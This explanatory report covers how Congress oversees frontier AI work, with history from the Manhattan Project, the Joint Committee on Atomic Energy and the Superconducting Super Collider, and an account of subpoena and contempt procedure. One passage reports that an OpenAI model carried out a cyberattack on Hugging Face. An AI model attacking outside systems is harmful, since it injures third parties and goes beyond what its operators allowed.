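# Legislative oversight of AI development projects: how elected officials inspect, fund and set conditions on frontier AI work

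## What is legislative oversight, and which AI projects does it reach?

In legislative oversight, elected members and their staff review the conduct of public bodies and the companies those bodies deal with or may regulate. A legislature (such as a congress, parliament or city council) passes laws and votes public money, and its members use oversight to find out what happened afterwards.

Legislative oversight in the United States is nearly as old as the Constitution. In November 1791 a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated an army under General Arthur St. Clair, and the House of Representatives set up a special committee to investigate. The committee asked St. Clair and the Secretary of War to testify and requested papers from George Washington's administration. Washington decided to cooperate, but he and his cabinet concluded that a president should refuse to release papers if doing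 so would harm the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook from the nonpartisan research staff who serve Congress, traces two lasting practices to that episode. Administrations normally comply with requests, but presidents sometimes claim a right to refuse.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them, fits poorly into the tradition of legislative oversight. The Congressional Research Service defines congressional oversight in terms of federal agencies, their programs and how they carry out policy, but adds in its manual that the same lessons generally apply to private companies. How far they apply matters a great deal for AI because developers, the companies that train the leading models, mostly use private money.

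### Committees, chairs and the minority

Congress does most of its oversight through committees, which are groups of members assigned to a subject. One committee in each chamber can look into almost anything the federal government does. In the House it is Oversight and Government Reform, and in the Senate it is Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Other committees keep to their own subjects, and the appropriations committees in each chamber review agencies' spending every year. The public sees the hearings, but much more of the work consists of staff asking for documents and briefings, which agencies and companies often supply without a legal order.

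A committee's chair comes from the chamber's majority party. The chair sets the agenda, runs the hearings and can issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to produce documents or testify. The senior member from the other party is called the ranking member. Minority members can call a limited number of witnesses, and in the House each gets up to five minutes to question every witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). They can also write to companies, publish their own findings and ask government auditors to investigate. They cannot open an official investigation, convene an official hearing or issue a subpoena, so a company can decline to answer a minority member's letter.

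Control of a chamber matters because it largely determines who can issue subpoenas. Nearly every House committee chair can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. Most Senate chairs need either the ranking member's consent or a committee vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress' Subpoena and Oversight Changes Merit Businesses' Review*, but a united majority wins that vote. A few seats changing hands can therefore give subpoena power to a member who could previously only request information.

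Members use these powers to find out whether programs work and whether officials obey the law, but also to win publicity and votes and to gather material to use against the other party. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, treats oversight as partly symbol and partly signal, and finds that Congress does it more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. A hearing held for publicity can still produce useful testimony, so motive alone is a poor guide to an inquiry's value.

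### Government-run, government-bought and privately funded projects

What a committee can do about an AI project depends largely on who pays for it.

Congress has the most control over projects that the government runs itself, such as a defense program or AI research at a national laboratory. Under the Constitution, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. Congress can define the purpose narrowly, change the sum or forbid spending on a named activity. It can also reorganize or abolish the agency, and senators can question the people nominated to lead it. Getting information about a project is often harder than controlling it, because a president may claim executive privilege, a qualified right to keep deliberations confidential, and much defense work is classified.

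Other projects belong to companies, but the government buys the product or supports the work with a grant. This funding gives Congress power over the agency and, through the contract, some influence over the company. Congress can tell an agency to include testing, reporting or access requirements in the terms. That influence extends only as far as the contract, so selling a chatbot to a government department does not open the developer's next training run to inspection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists federal agencies' use of AI-powered surveillance tools among the subjects Democrats plan to examine. That would be oversight of a purchase, and it could be extensive without covering how the seller builds its models.

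Private investors fund most frontier training. Congress has no appropriation to withhold from privately funded projects, but it can still demand information about them. A committee's investigation must fall within its jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose. The Supreme Court has held that the power to investigate covers laws Congress might need as well as laws it has already passed, so a committee considering an AI safety law can question a developer that has never received public money. In 2021, the House amended its rules to make explicit that committees may subpoena private entities.

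Committees can also learn about private business from the government's own files. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released export licensing records from the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues report that, according to the records, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped. Congress had not funded the chips, but it could see the sales because the sellers needed a license.

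| Who pays | Money | Contracts | Compelled information | Legislation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government runs the project | Congress sets the sum and purpose, and can ban a use | Matter only for outside suppliers | Available, within limits of privilege and secrecy | Can create, reshape or end the program |
| Government buys or supports it | Covers the public share of the work | Can require tests, reports or access | Available against both agency and company | Can set rules for purchases and grants |
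| Private investors pay | Little or nothing to withhold | None, unless the company also sells to government | Available if the inquiry serves a legislative purpose | The main way to impose lasting duties |

The sorting applies to individual projects, and one company may have several. A developer can hold a defense contract while training its next model with investors' money, and Congress can attach spending conditions only to the contract work.

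### What $10 million and $725 billion measure

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, based on a count made after their first-quarter results. That is about 72,500 times CAISI's funding.

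Congress can direct only a small share of the industry's money through its spending votes. Members could eliminate CAISI's funding without slowing any private training run. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks the agency needs closer to $100 million a year. Even with that tenfold increase, the ratio of industry money to CAISI's budget would be 7,250 to one. The difference also affects hiring. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the House science committee that the experts CAISI needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

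But the ratio is a bad measure of how much AI work escapes scrutiny. Capital spending covers land, buildings, power equipment and chips, and much of the resulting computing capacity runs finished models or serves ordinary cloud customers. Some of Amazon's spending pays for warehouses. The list also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. CAISI, in turn, is only one of the government offices that spend money on AI. Testing a model should cost far less than building the data center that trained it, so there is no reason to expect the two sums to be close. Comparing CAISI's budget with what developers spend on testing their own models would better show whether the public testers can keep up.

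### Patrols and alarms

Legislators also usually know less than the people they oversee, and more money would not change that. Political scientists have long disagreed about what this means when a legislature delegates decisions to government officials. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two camps. Some scholars assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating a decision means giving it up. Others point to how much oversight legislatures do and assume that it is enough to deal with the problem. Either assumption could be true in one case and false in another.

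In both, the expert also knows the answer and may or may not share it, which is only partly true of frontier AI. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If she is right, even an honest developer could be unable to give a committee the explanation it asked for.

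Legislators look for problems in two broad ways, usually called "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, terms that come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, hoping to catch violations and discourage others. The yearly budget hearing is a standard example. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organized groups examine what an agency does, complain about it and seek a remedy. Members then focus on the problems that have been reported.

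The Congressional Research Service illustrates fire-alarm oversight with the veterans' hospitals scandal of 2014. News organizations and the department's inspector general reported that veterans were waiting a long time for care and that some had died while waiting. Congress responded with bipartisan investigations and then a law. Outsiders can watch far more than members and their staff could, and in more depth, but this approach works only if somebody can see the problem and has a reason to report it.

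Both methods are less effective when applied to a private developer. Appropriators do not review a company's training plans at an annual budget hearing. Alarms are also less reliable, because few people outside a developer can observe a training run, whereas patients and their families knew about the hospital queues.

An alarm went off in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that makes open-source AI tools. The next day, Obernolte cited the attack at a House hearing as a reason to strengthen CAISI. That attack had a victim outside the company. If a failure stayed inside a developer's own systems, outsiders might have no reason to complain, and Congress would then depend on the company or one of its employees to report it.

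Several proposals now before Congress try to fill one gap or the other. Mandatory incident reporting would alert Congress when something goes wrong. Continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, another idea the Associated Press lists, would have outside specialists do the routine monitoring in place of members. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members from both parties launched in November, plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an incident and advise Congress on a response. But a caucus is a voluntary group and has no subpoena power of its own.

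### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. By December 1 they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and led the Senate 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The 56 include two independents (Singh 2026, *A Third Impeachment?*).

The new members' terms begin at noon on Sunday, January 3, 2027, though Congress may by law choose another day for its first meeting. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) notes that nine of the last 15 Congresses opened on another date. The House then has to adopt its rules, and its committees have to file oversight plans. Most of the new chairs will probably be the current ranking members, but in mid-November The Rio Times' *Who Gets the Gavels in the New Congress* (2026) still described them as expected rather than elected.

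The change gives Democrats more power to investigate than to legislate, so for the next two years they may find it easier to make a developer answer questions than to place a new legal duty on it. A committee can issue a subpoena without asking the president or the other chamber. Most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Hindustan Times, *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep*, 2026), and Democrats are four short. President Donald Trump has also promised to veto bills he opposes, though he says he is open to deals. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

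They have promised to ask about many subjects, including AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and the administration's decisions on chip exports. It is less clear which committees will ask. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI as of October, but some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats have not decided whether to create a new committee either.

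Robert Garcia, who expects to chair the House oversight committee, has sent 12 notices asking recipients to preserve documents, Singh reports. He sent them as a ranking member, without the power to compel anyone. Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December, while Republicans still chaired the committees. Under the new majority, Democrats don't take over any committee until January, so no Democratic chair has yet subpoenaed an AI company.

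## How did Congress oversee the Manhattan Project and later large technical projects?

Congress has mostly overseen large technical projects that the government funded itself, and its scrutiny has varied widely. During the Second World War, it spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, while only a handful of members knew what the money was for. A specialist committee then oversaw the country's atomic energy work for three decades. In 1993, after years of audits and hearings, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator.

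### Hiding the bomb in the army's budget

The earliest atomic research was cheap enough to need little concealment. The Uranium Committee, a government group that studied whether a bomb was possible, got its funds through the Bureau of Standards, a civilian science agency, without Congress's knowledge. In December 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants to make the bomb's fuel. Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime science office, had itemized $500 million in a report earlier that month, but the government eventually invested more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

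General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, at first needed no new vote because he drew on money that Congress had already given the War Department. According to Groves's later account, quoted in Pry (2010), *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, most of this money came until July 1945 from two army accounts, "Engineer Service" and "Expediting Production", whose names did not reveal the project. For fiscal years 1945 and 1946 the project needed new funds, and the War Department hid those requests inside other ones. By the end of 1946 the project had spent $2.191 billion.

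The Manhattan Project's funding was secret, but its construction drew attention. In June 1943 a Senate committee under Senator Harry Truman of Missouri began asking why the government was acquiring land near Pasco, Washington. The land was for the Hanford works, which would make plutonium. Truman's committee investigated waste in the defense program, and a Senate resolution had given it subpoena power in 1941. According to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*, congressional investigators at the time could often get a subpoena just by telephoning their chairman.

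Truman did not use the power. Groves had Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, ask Truman to leave the site out of his inquiry. OSTI's *Harry Truman*, an Energy Department history, records that Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for what happened there. Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

Congress relied mostly on its trust in Stimson. Bush later argued that successful politicians are good at judging whom to trust, and that Congress put billions into the bomb because its leaders trusted Stimson. His argument has some merit, though he was one of the men who had needed the money. Trusting an honest official also does not reveal his mistakes, and in 1943 nobody could be sure that the plants would work.

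### What the leaders heard in 1944

By early 1944 the project needed too much new money for the War Department to manage alone. In February, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin.

The briefing was fairly thorough. Groves recalled that Stimson covered past spending, available funds, future needs and an approximate schedule for finishing the work. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into plans for the war, and Bush described the science and what the weapon might do. The three legislators approved without reservation and said that the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

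They also agreed that the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where it had put the project's funding requests in the spending bill. Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin, and the three would ask a few appropriators not to question those items. Other members would hear only the most general reasons. Four senators also received briefings, including the chairman and the senior Republican of the subcommittee on military appropriations. Pry therefore counts seven informed members, while Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* counts eight. It also says that Congress approved $800 million for the project in 1944 in an innocuous clause.

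Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and asked it not to inquire what the money was for. By his account, the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. Tydings was paraphrasing an old conversation, so he may have embellished it.

The leaders could judge whether the sums were affordable, whether the schedule made sense in a war and whether serious people supported the request, but they had no way to check the physics. Bush, who explained the science to them, was also one of the project's main sponsors, and Groves's account mentions no outside scientist who could have argued against the project.

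### Engel's demand and the visit to Oak Ridge

Seven members of Congress had been told about the project, but the other 500 or so noticed it anyway. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, had to get the project's money from the appropriations subcommittees, and he described the problem to Stimson on February 25 in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). The project employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting them. Members were hearing from constituents about great waste and expensive housing, and they were growing impatient because officials would tell them nothing. These complaints were a kind of fire alarm, although the people complaining did not know what the project was.

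In early 1944, Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee on military appropriations, insisted on visiting the project at once to check the stories, but Patterson talked him out of it. The War Department also refused to let the Truman Committee visit the Pasco site. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from 1965, Groves recalled advising Stimson on how to keep a congressman away from Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project enriched uranium.

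The department's need for money eventually weakened its position. In February 1945 "Expediting Production" was running short, and Patterson asked the House subcommittee on deficiencies, which handled extra requests during the year, for permission to move other army funds into it. In closed session he told the members that the project had spent $1.2 billion, but he declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection, but Engel was very angry by then.

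On February 24 Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two other members, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself. He named people who vouched for it and pointed out that some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the money was for, and threatened to demand an investigation. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, roads, housing and industrial plant.

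Patterson told Stimson that he had to decide by Tuesday night, because the House would debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday. Patterson recommended giving Engel the figures, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the two main sites.

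In May 1945 five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel and Taber, toured Oak Ridge, and afterwards they supported the project's request for the next fiscal year. They saw that the money had gone into factories, roads and houses, which answered the rumors they had heard, but they could not tell from the tour whether the factories would produce enough uranium for a bomb before the war ended.

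Engel's persistence is the best evidence that appropriators had power over the project even when they knew almost nothing about it. He got a site visit because the War Department had to keep asking Congress for money. But he was never likely to stop the work, and there is no evidence in the record that his questions delayed it.

The bomb's success does not show that secrecy was worth the loss of scrutiny, because the same arrangements could have hidden a badly run project. The secrecy was also incomplete, and Pry notes that Soviet spies penetrated the project while nearly all of Congress remained unaware of it. Aftergood (2014) counts more than 1,500 wartime leak investigations and sees the project as the template for later secret programs, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

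Most of this arrangement depended on the government being the only customer. Stimson could take responsibility for the entire American effort, and Rayburn could settle its funding with him in one meeting. Frontier AI work is spread across several competing developers, so a congressional leader briefed confidentially by one would learn little about the others. A confidential briefing for a few senior members might still be a sensible way to share classified test results, if someone other than the developer gave part of it.

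Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called for a second Manhattan Project to secure American predominance in AI, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. If that project ever includes a classified, government-run program to train a frontier model, members of Congress could face Engel's problem again.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress resumed its usual role soon after the atomic bombings of Japan. The government published an account of the project, the Smyth Report, on August 12, 1945. That autumn the Senate set up a special committee to write a law on atomic energy. When Groves testified before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on November 28, the senators had their own scientific adviser present, the physicist Edward Condon. The House leaders do not seem to have had such an adviser in 1944.

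The main dispute was over who should control the work. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, scientists feared that continued military control would signal to the world that the United States saw atomic power chiefly as a weapon. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, largely gave them what they wanted by transferring the laboratories and plants to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

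The same 1946 act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the Commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. The act required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The Commission therefore had to volunteer information, including bad news, whereas a committee that relies on requesting documents has to know enough to ask. A 1954 law placed a similar duty on the Defense Department for its atomic work.

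The Joint Committee also controlled atomic energy legislation. Joint committees normally only study a subject, but this one received bills that dealt mainly with atomic energy in both chambers and could report its own bills to both floors. When the House and Senate passed different versions of an atomic energy bill, members of the Joint Committee usually negotiated the final text.

The Joint Committee gained control over the Commission's budget more slowly. From 1954, the Commission could not build new plants without an authorization, a law that approves a program but normally does not fund it. In 1963 Congress extended that requirement to the Commission's whole budget. The appropriations committees still approved the funding, but the Joint Committee now examined the Commission's plans every year.

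Long service gave the committee's members knowledge that Engel and Truman never had. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, served from the committee's start until he retired from Congress in 1974, and attended classified briefings under six presidents. The committee had its own professional staff and could choose to air scientific arguments in public. In 1957, for example, Holifield ran long hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, where scientists openly disagreed about the danger.

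A dispute over a reactor near Detroit tested the Commission's duty to inform Congress. In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build an experimental fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The Commission's safety advisers concluded that they did not yet have enough information to say it could run there without endangering the public. Congress learned of these doubts from a dissenting commissioner. The Commission resisted publishing the advisers' report and granted a construction permit anyway.

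The Joint Committee objected, and the next year Congress gave the safety advisers a permanent basis in law and required the Commission to publish their reports on proposed reactors. A dissenter had supplied the most important information, which the statutory duty alone had not produced. The committee then had the knowledge and the power to change the rules.

In the same law, Congress also limited what a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident and put $500 million of government money behind private insurance. The Joint Committee wrote both parts. People found the committee hard to classify because it wanted more openness about reactor safety and also wanted companies to build reactors.

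Critics came to see the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a promoter of the program it was supposed to oversee. In 1949 its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb over the objections of the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisers. During the 1950s Democrats on the committee complained that the Commission was developing civilian reactors too slowly and tried to make it build some itself. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged in *Government of the Atom* (1963) that the committee was probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. It used much of that power to push for more and faster development of atomic energy.

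Congress had told the Commission to develop atomic energy, so the committee's defenders could argue that pushing it to do so was a kind of oversight. That argument is reasonable for the 1950s but much weaker for the 1970s, when opponents of nuclear power were questioning whether emergency cooling systems would work and whether the country should be building so many reactors. Members who had spent twenty years promoting the technology were badly placed to treat those questions as open.

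Congress eventually decided that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. It split the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1975, and reactor safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thus lost the agency it had overseen from the start. Several of its senior members had retired, environmental groups wanted it abolished, and other committees wanted its jurisdiction over energy policy. The House took away its power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished it by law that September.

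It is hard to say how much of this was about safety and how much was about jurisdiction, because the reformers and the rival committees wanted the same thing. Committee chairs still care about jurisdiction, judging by the recent lobbying against a select committee on AI.

Congress kept the idea of continuous disclosure, and in 1980 it wrote the words "fully and currently informed" into the law on oversight of the intelligence agencies. It could in principle place the same duty on AI developers, but they have competitors, which the Atomic Energy Commission did not in 1946. A developer that told a committee about its next model would worry about a leak to a rival, and it would have a commercial reason to interpret "fully" as narrowly as possible.

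The period from 1954, when private companies could own reactors under a license, is closer to the present situation. The Joint Committee followed their work largely through the Commission, which had its own engineers and could refuse permission to build. No federal agency licenses frontier models in that way. Without such an agency, an AI committee would have to collect and check technical information from several companies itself. It would also have to guard against the Joint Committee's main fault, since the members most eager to join might be those with AI companies in their districts.

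### The Superconducting Super Collider

Congress knew about the Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. It would have collided protons at about twenty times the energy of the best American machine. President Ronald Reagan approved it in January 1987. The Energy Department paid for most of it, and a consortium of universities ran the laboratory.

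The estimated cost went from $4.4 billion in 1987 to $5.9 billion in 1989, $8.25 billion in early 1991 and roughly $11 billion in 1993. Those figures exaggerate the growth somewhat, because the first one left out future inflation. Much of the increase announced in 1991 came from a redesign, after physicists concluded that the beam needed more room inside the magnets and that the protons should enter the main ring at a higher energy. The last increase was partly political, because the Clinton administration proposed to spend less each year and finish the machine about three years later, which raised the total cost.

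Early in 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the project was over budget and behind schedule, and that the laboratory lacked a fully working system for comparing money spent with work completed. In June, John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who ran the House Energy and Commerce Committee's investigations, held a hearing on the project's mismanagement. Other auditors had found spending on office plants and Christmas parties, which was trivial in amount but easy to explain on television.

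The House voted 232 to 181 in June 1992 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, but the Senate preserved its funding. In June 1993 the House voted against the project again, 280 to 150. The Senate again voted to fund it, and negotiators put $640 million for it into the final spending bill. In October the House sent the bill back, 282 to 143, and Congress then redirected the $640 million to shutting the project down. By then the collider had cost about $2 billion, and workers had dug some 14 miles of tunnel.

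People still disagree about why Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider. The audits most directly support mismanagement as the explanation. The laboratory had no reliable comparison of cost and progress, so it could not convince members that $11 billion would be the last estimate. But mismanagement may not fully explain the decision. A quarter of the tunnel had been dug, and Congress does not usually cancel large federal projects that far into construction, even though they often go over budget.

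A changed budget climate also hurt every expensive project. The Cold War was over, the deficit was large, and the 1992 election had brought in more than a hundred new House members, many of whom had promised to cut spending. Yet the day before its June 1993 vote on the collider, the House voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station, although the station's cost had also grown. Luck may have decided such a close vote, but the result suggests that tight budgets alone were not enough to end a project.

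One difference was that Europe, Japan and Canada had agreed to build parts of the station. The collider's backers hoped for about $1.7 billion from abroad but got very little, and Japan, the most important prospect, never committed. Washington had chosen the design and the site before it seriously asked others to pay. Other governments also had good reason to hesitate over a machine that the House kept trying to cancel, and the continued lack of foreign money gave the House more reason to cancel it. Foreign reluctance is therefore hard to treat as a separate cause of the collider's cancellation.

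Some physicists, who were used to building accelerators with fairly little paperwork, blamed the overseers. The Energy Department had set up a large office in Texas to supervise them. Roy Schwitters, the laboratory's director, complained to the *New York Times* in 1993 of "the revenge of the C students" and said that bureaucrats and politicians were sapping his staff's time.

The reviews explain little of the cost, although they may well have been tiresome and taken up many working days. The redesign had pushed the estimate past $8 billion two years before the 1993 hearings, and the auditors were complaining that the project lacked a control system it should have had from the beginning. Congress probably slowed the work more through its spending votes than through its audits, because engineers could answer auditors' questions and keep working but could not buy magnets until the money arrived.

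In *Tunnel Visions* (2015), Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb blame several of these causes, along with the clash between physicists and managers from the defense industry and the decision to build on empty land in Texas instead of extending the existing Fermilab site in Illinois. Their account seems more convincing than any single explanation, although it makes it hard to say what would have saved the Superconducting Super Collider.

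Congress could audit and cancel a publicly funded AI project, such as a government computing center for researchers, in much the same way. A private developer that overruns its budget has to satisfy its investors, who care about returns and may gladly fund a faster and riskier schedule. Investors also don't have to publish their findings, so members of Congress would not have the long paper trail that let them argue about the collider.

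Cancelling a public AI project would also do less to stop the work than cancelling the Texas collider did. European physicists went ahead with a smaller machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and in 2012 they used it to find the Higgs boson, a particle the Texas collider had been meant to look for. The discovery came almost twenty years after the cancellation, partly because nobody else had a comparable accelerator under construction in 1993. Several companies are already training their own AI models, so if Congress cancelled a public project today, the government might simply lose some of the staff who could tell it what those companies were doing.

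## What can a committee make an AI company hand over or answer?

A congressional committee can legally compel an AI company to produce almost any document that would help Congress write a law, including documents the company considers secret. But compelling a company can take more than a year, and most inquiries never reach that point.

### From a letter to a subpoena

A committee can skip steps or repeat them, but an inquiry that meets resistance usually follows this order.

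| Step | Who decides | What refusal costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | Any member can send one | No legal penalty, but bad publicity and perhaps a subpoena |
| Written reply or staff briefing | The company, after talks with staff | The same |
| Transcribed interview | The witness | Perhaps a subpoena to testify under oath |
| Hearing invitation | The chair invites and the witness accepts or declines | An empty chair on camera, and perhaps a subpoena |
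| Subpoena | Usually the chair in the House; usually the chair with the ranking member's consent, or a committee vote, in the Senate | The risk of contempt |
| Contempt vote | The committee, then the full chamber | A referral to prosecutors or a lawsuit |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department, then a court | Jail, a fine or both |
| Civil suit | A federal judge | An order to comply, with penalties for defying it |

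A company's lawyers first check who signed a letter requesting information, because a chair who gets no answer can issue a subpoena, while a minority member has few other ways to compel one. Under one federal statute, seven members of the House oversight committee, or five members of its Senate counterpart, can request information from federal agencies. They could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for its files on a developer, but the statute doesn't let them question the developer itself. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce the statute even against an agency.

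Minority letters deserve more attention than usual in December 2026, because some of the Democrats who wrote to AI companies this year expect to become committee chairs in January. A company that ignored their questions may then receive the same questions in a subpoena.

A company can legally ignore a letter, but willfully lying to a committee in an investigation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the person was not under oath. Hiding or destroying documents to obstruct an inquiry is a separate offense. The false-statement law applies to investigations under a committee's authority, so it is less clear that it covers a reply to a minority member.

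The company's lawyers then usually call the committee's staff. They may be able to narrow the request or resolve it without a hearing, according to a law firm's November advice in the National Law Review. The company might offer a briefing in which its engineers explain an incident. Briefings are quick and help staff find out which documents exist, but the company chooses the speakers and slides.

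If staff want a fuller record, they can ask an employee to sit for a voluntary transcribed interview. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that many witnesses who testify in private do so this way. A committee can instead compel a deposition, which is formal questioning under oath, and House rules let committee lawyers conduct one without any member present. In the current Congress, every standing House committee except Rules can take depositions, but most have that power only through a resolution that the new House would need to renew in January.

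Witnesses cannot choose whether to testify in public or behind closed doors. In December 2023, Hunter Biden, the president's son, refused to attend a closed deposition because he feared that two House committees would leak selected parts of it, and he offered to testify in public instead. The committees turned him down and considered contempt proceedings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Discretion in Obtaining Witness Testimony* (2023). He eventually sat for the deposition.

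A public hearing is a poor place to learn technical details, because each member has only a few minutes to ask questions and a chief executive can truthfully claim not to know the answers. When a committee wants technical information from an agency, the Congressional Research Service suggests giving witnesses specific questions in advance, which leaves them less room for vague answers. The same approach should work with an AI developer.

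A chair who still lacks the documents can use a subpoena. The chair of the House oversight committee must consult the ranking member first, but this duty does little to limit the chair, according to one law firm writing in the National Law Review.

Only two Senate panels let the chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. They are the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who expects to chair the full committee, has advertised for a policy adviser on AI security and safety, according to the National Law Review. If the committee keeps its rules, it will probably be the Senate's quickest way to get an AI company's files.

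A company generally cannot ask a court to cancel a congressional subpoena. To contest one, it has to refuse to comply, wait for the committee to act and then raise its objections as a defense. The main exception is for records that someone else holds. If a committee subpoenaed a cloud provider for a developer's logs, the developer could sue the provider to stop it from handing them over.

### Contempt, prosecution and lawsuits

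A committee that wants to punish a refusal normally needs a vote of its full chamber, and it can lose that vote. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed unused footage from *The Selling of the Pentagon*, a CBS documentary that critics said was deceptively edited. Frank Stanton, the network's president, refused on free-press grounds. The subcommittee voted unanimously for contempt and the full committee backed it 25 to 13, but the House, where several members worried about the effect on the press, sent the matter back to the committee. A developer with a sympathetic argument might also do better before the full chamber than in committee.

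If the chamber votes for criminal contempt, it refers the case to the Justice Department. The U.S. Code's *Refusal of witness to testify or produce papers* (2024) sets a jail term of one to twelve months and a fine of $100 to $1,000, although general sentencing law now allows larger fines. A company cannot go to jail, so a committee may address its subpoena to the chief executive.

Criminal contempt may not get a committee the information it needs. The Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to prosecute, and Congress could not make it charge an AI executive if it declined. Even a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents.

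A civil suit avoids both problems, because the chamber's own lawyers ask a judge to order the company to comply. The Senate has had a statute for this since 1978. The House has none, but it has won enforcement cases. In its suit against Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the House has standing to sue. The parties settled before the full court decided whether the House also needs a statute authorizing the suit, so a developer could again argue that it does.

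Either chamber could in theory send its Sergeant at Arms to arrest a witness and hold him until he talks. Neither appears to have used this power since the 1930s.

Law firms expect Democrats to pursue companies if the Trump administration resists their demands. A post in the National Law Review argues that refusing is riskier for companies than for the administration. This is plausible because a company has no executive privilege of its own, and the Senate can take it to court without the Justice Department's help. But law firms sell advice on these inquiries, so they have some reason to emphasize the danger.

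### What the Supreme Court allows

Congress's power to compel evidence from private citizens rests largely on a case that arose from a dispute over bank records. In 1924 the Senate was investigating whether Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute wrongdoers. His brother Mally, the president of an Ohio bank, ignored two subpoenas. The Senate had him arrested, but a federal judge freed him.

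The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). It reasoned that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information, and that "mere requests for such information often are unavailing." Each chamber could therefore compel a private person to give testimony it needed for lawmaking. The Senate had not stated a legislative purpose when it ordered the inquiry, but the Court presumed one because Congress could legislate on the Justice Department's work.

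The Court also held that neither chamber has a general power to inquire into private affairs. A witness may refuse to answer questions that fall outside the inquiry. A committee considering a law on AI incidents could easily justify requesting an incident log, but would have a weaker case for requesting an engineer's messages about his divorce.

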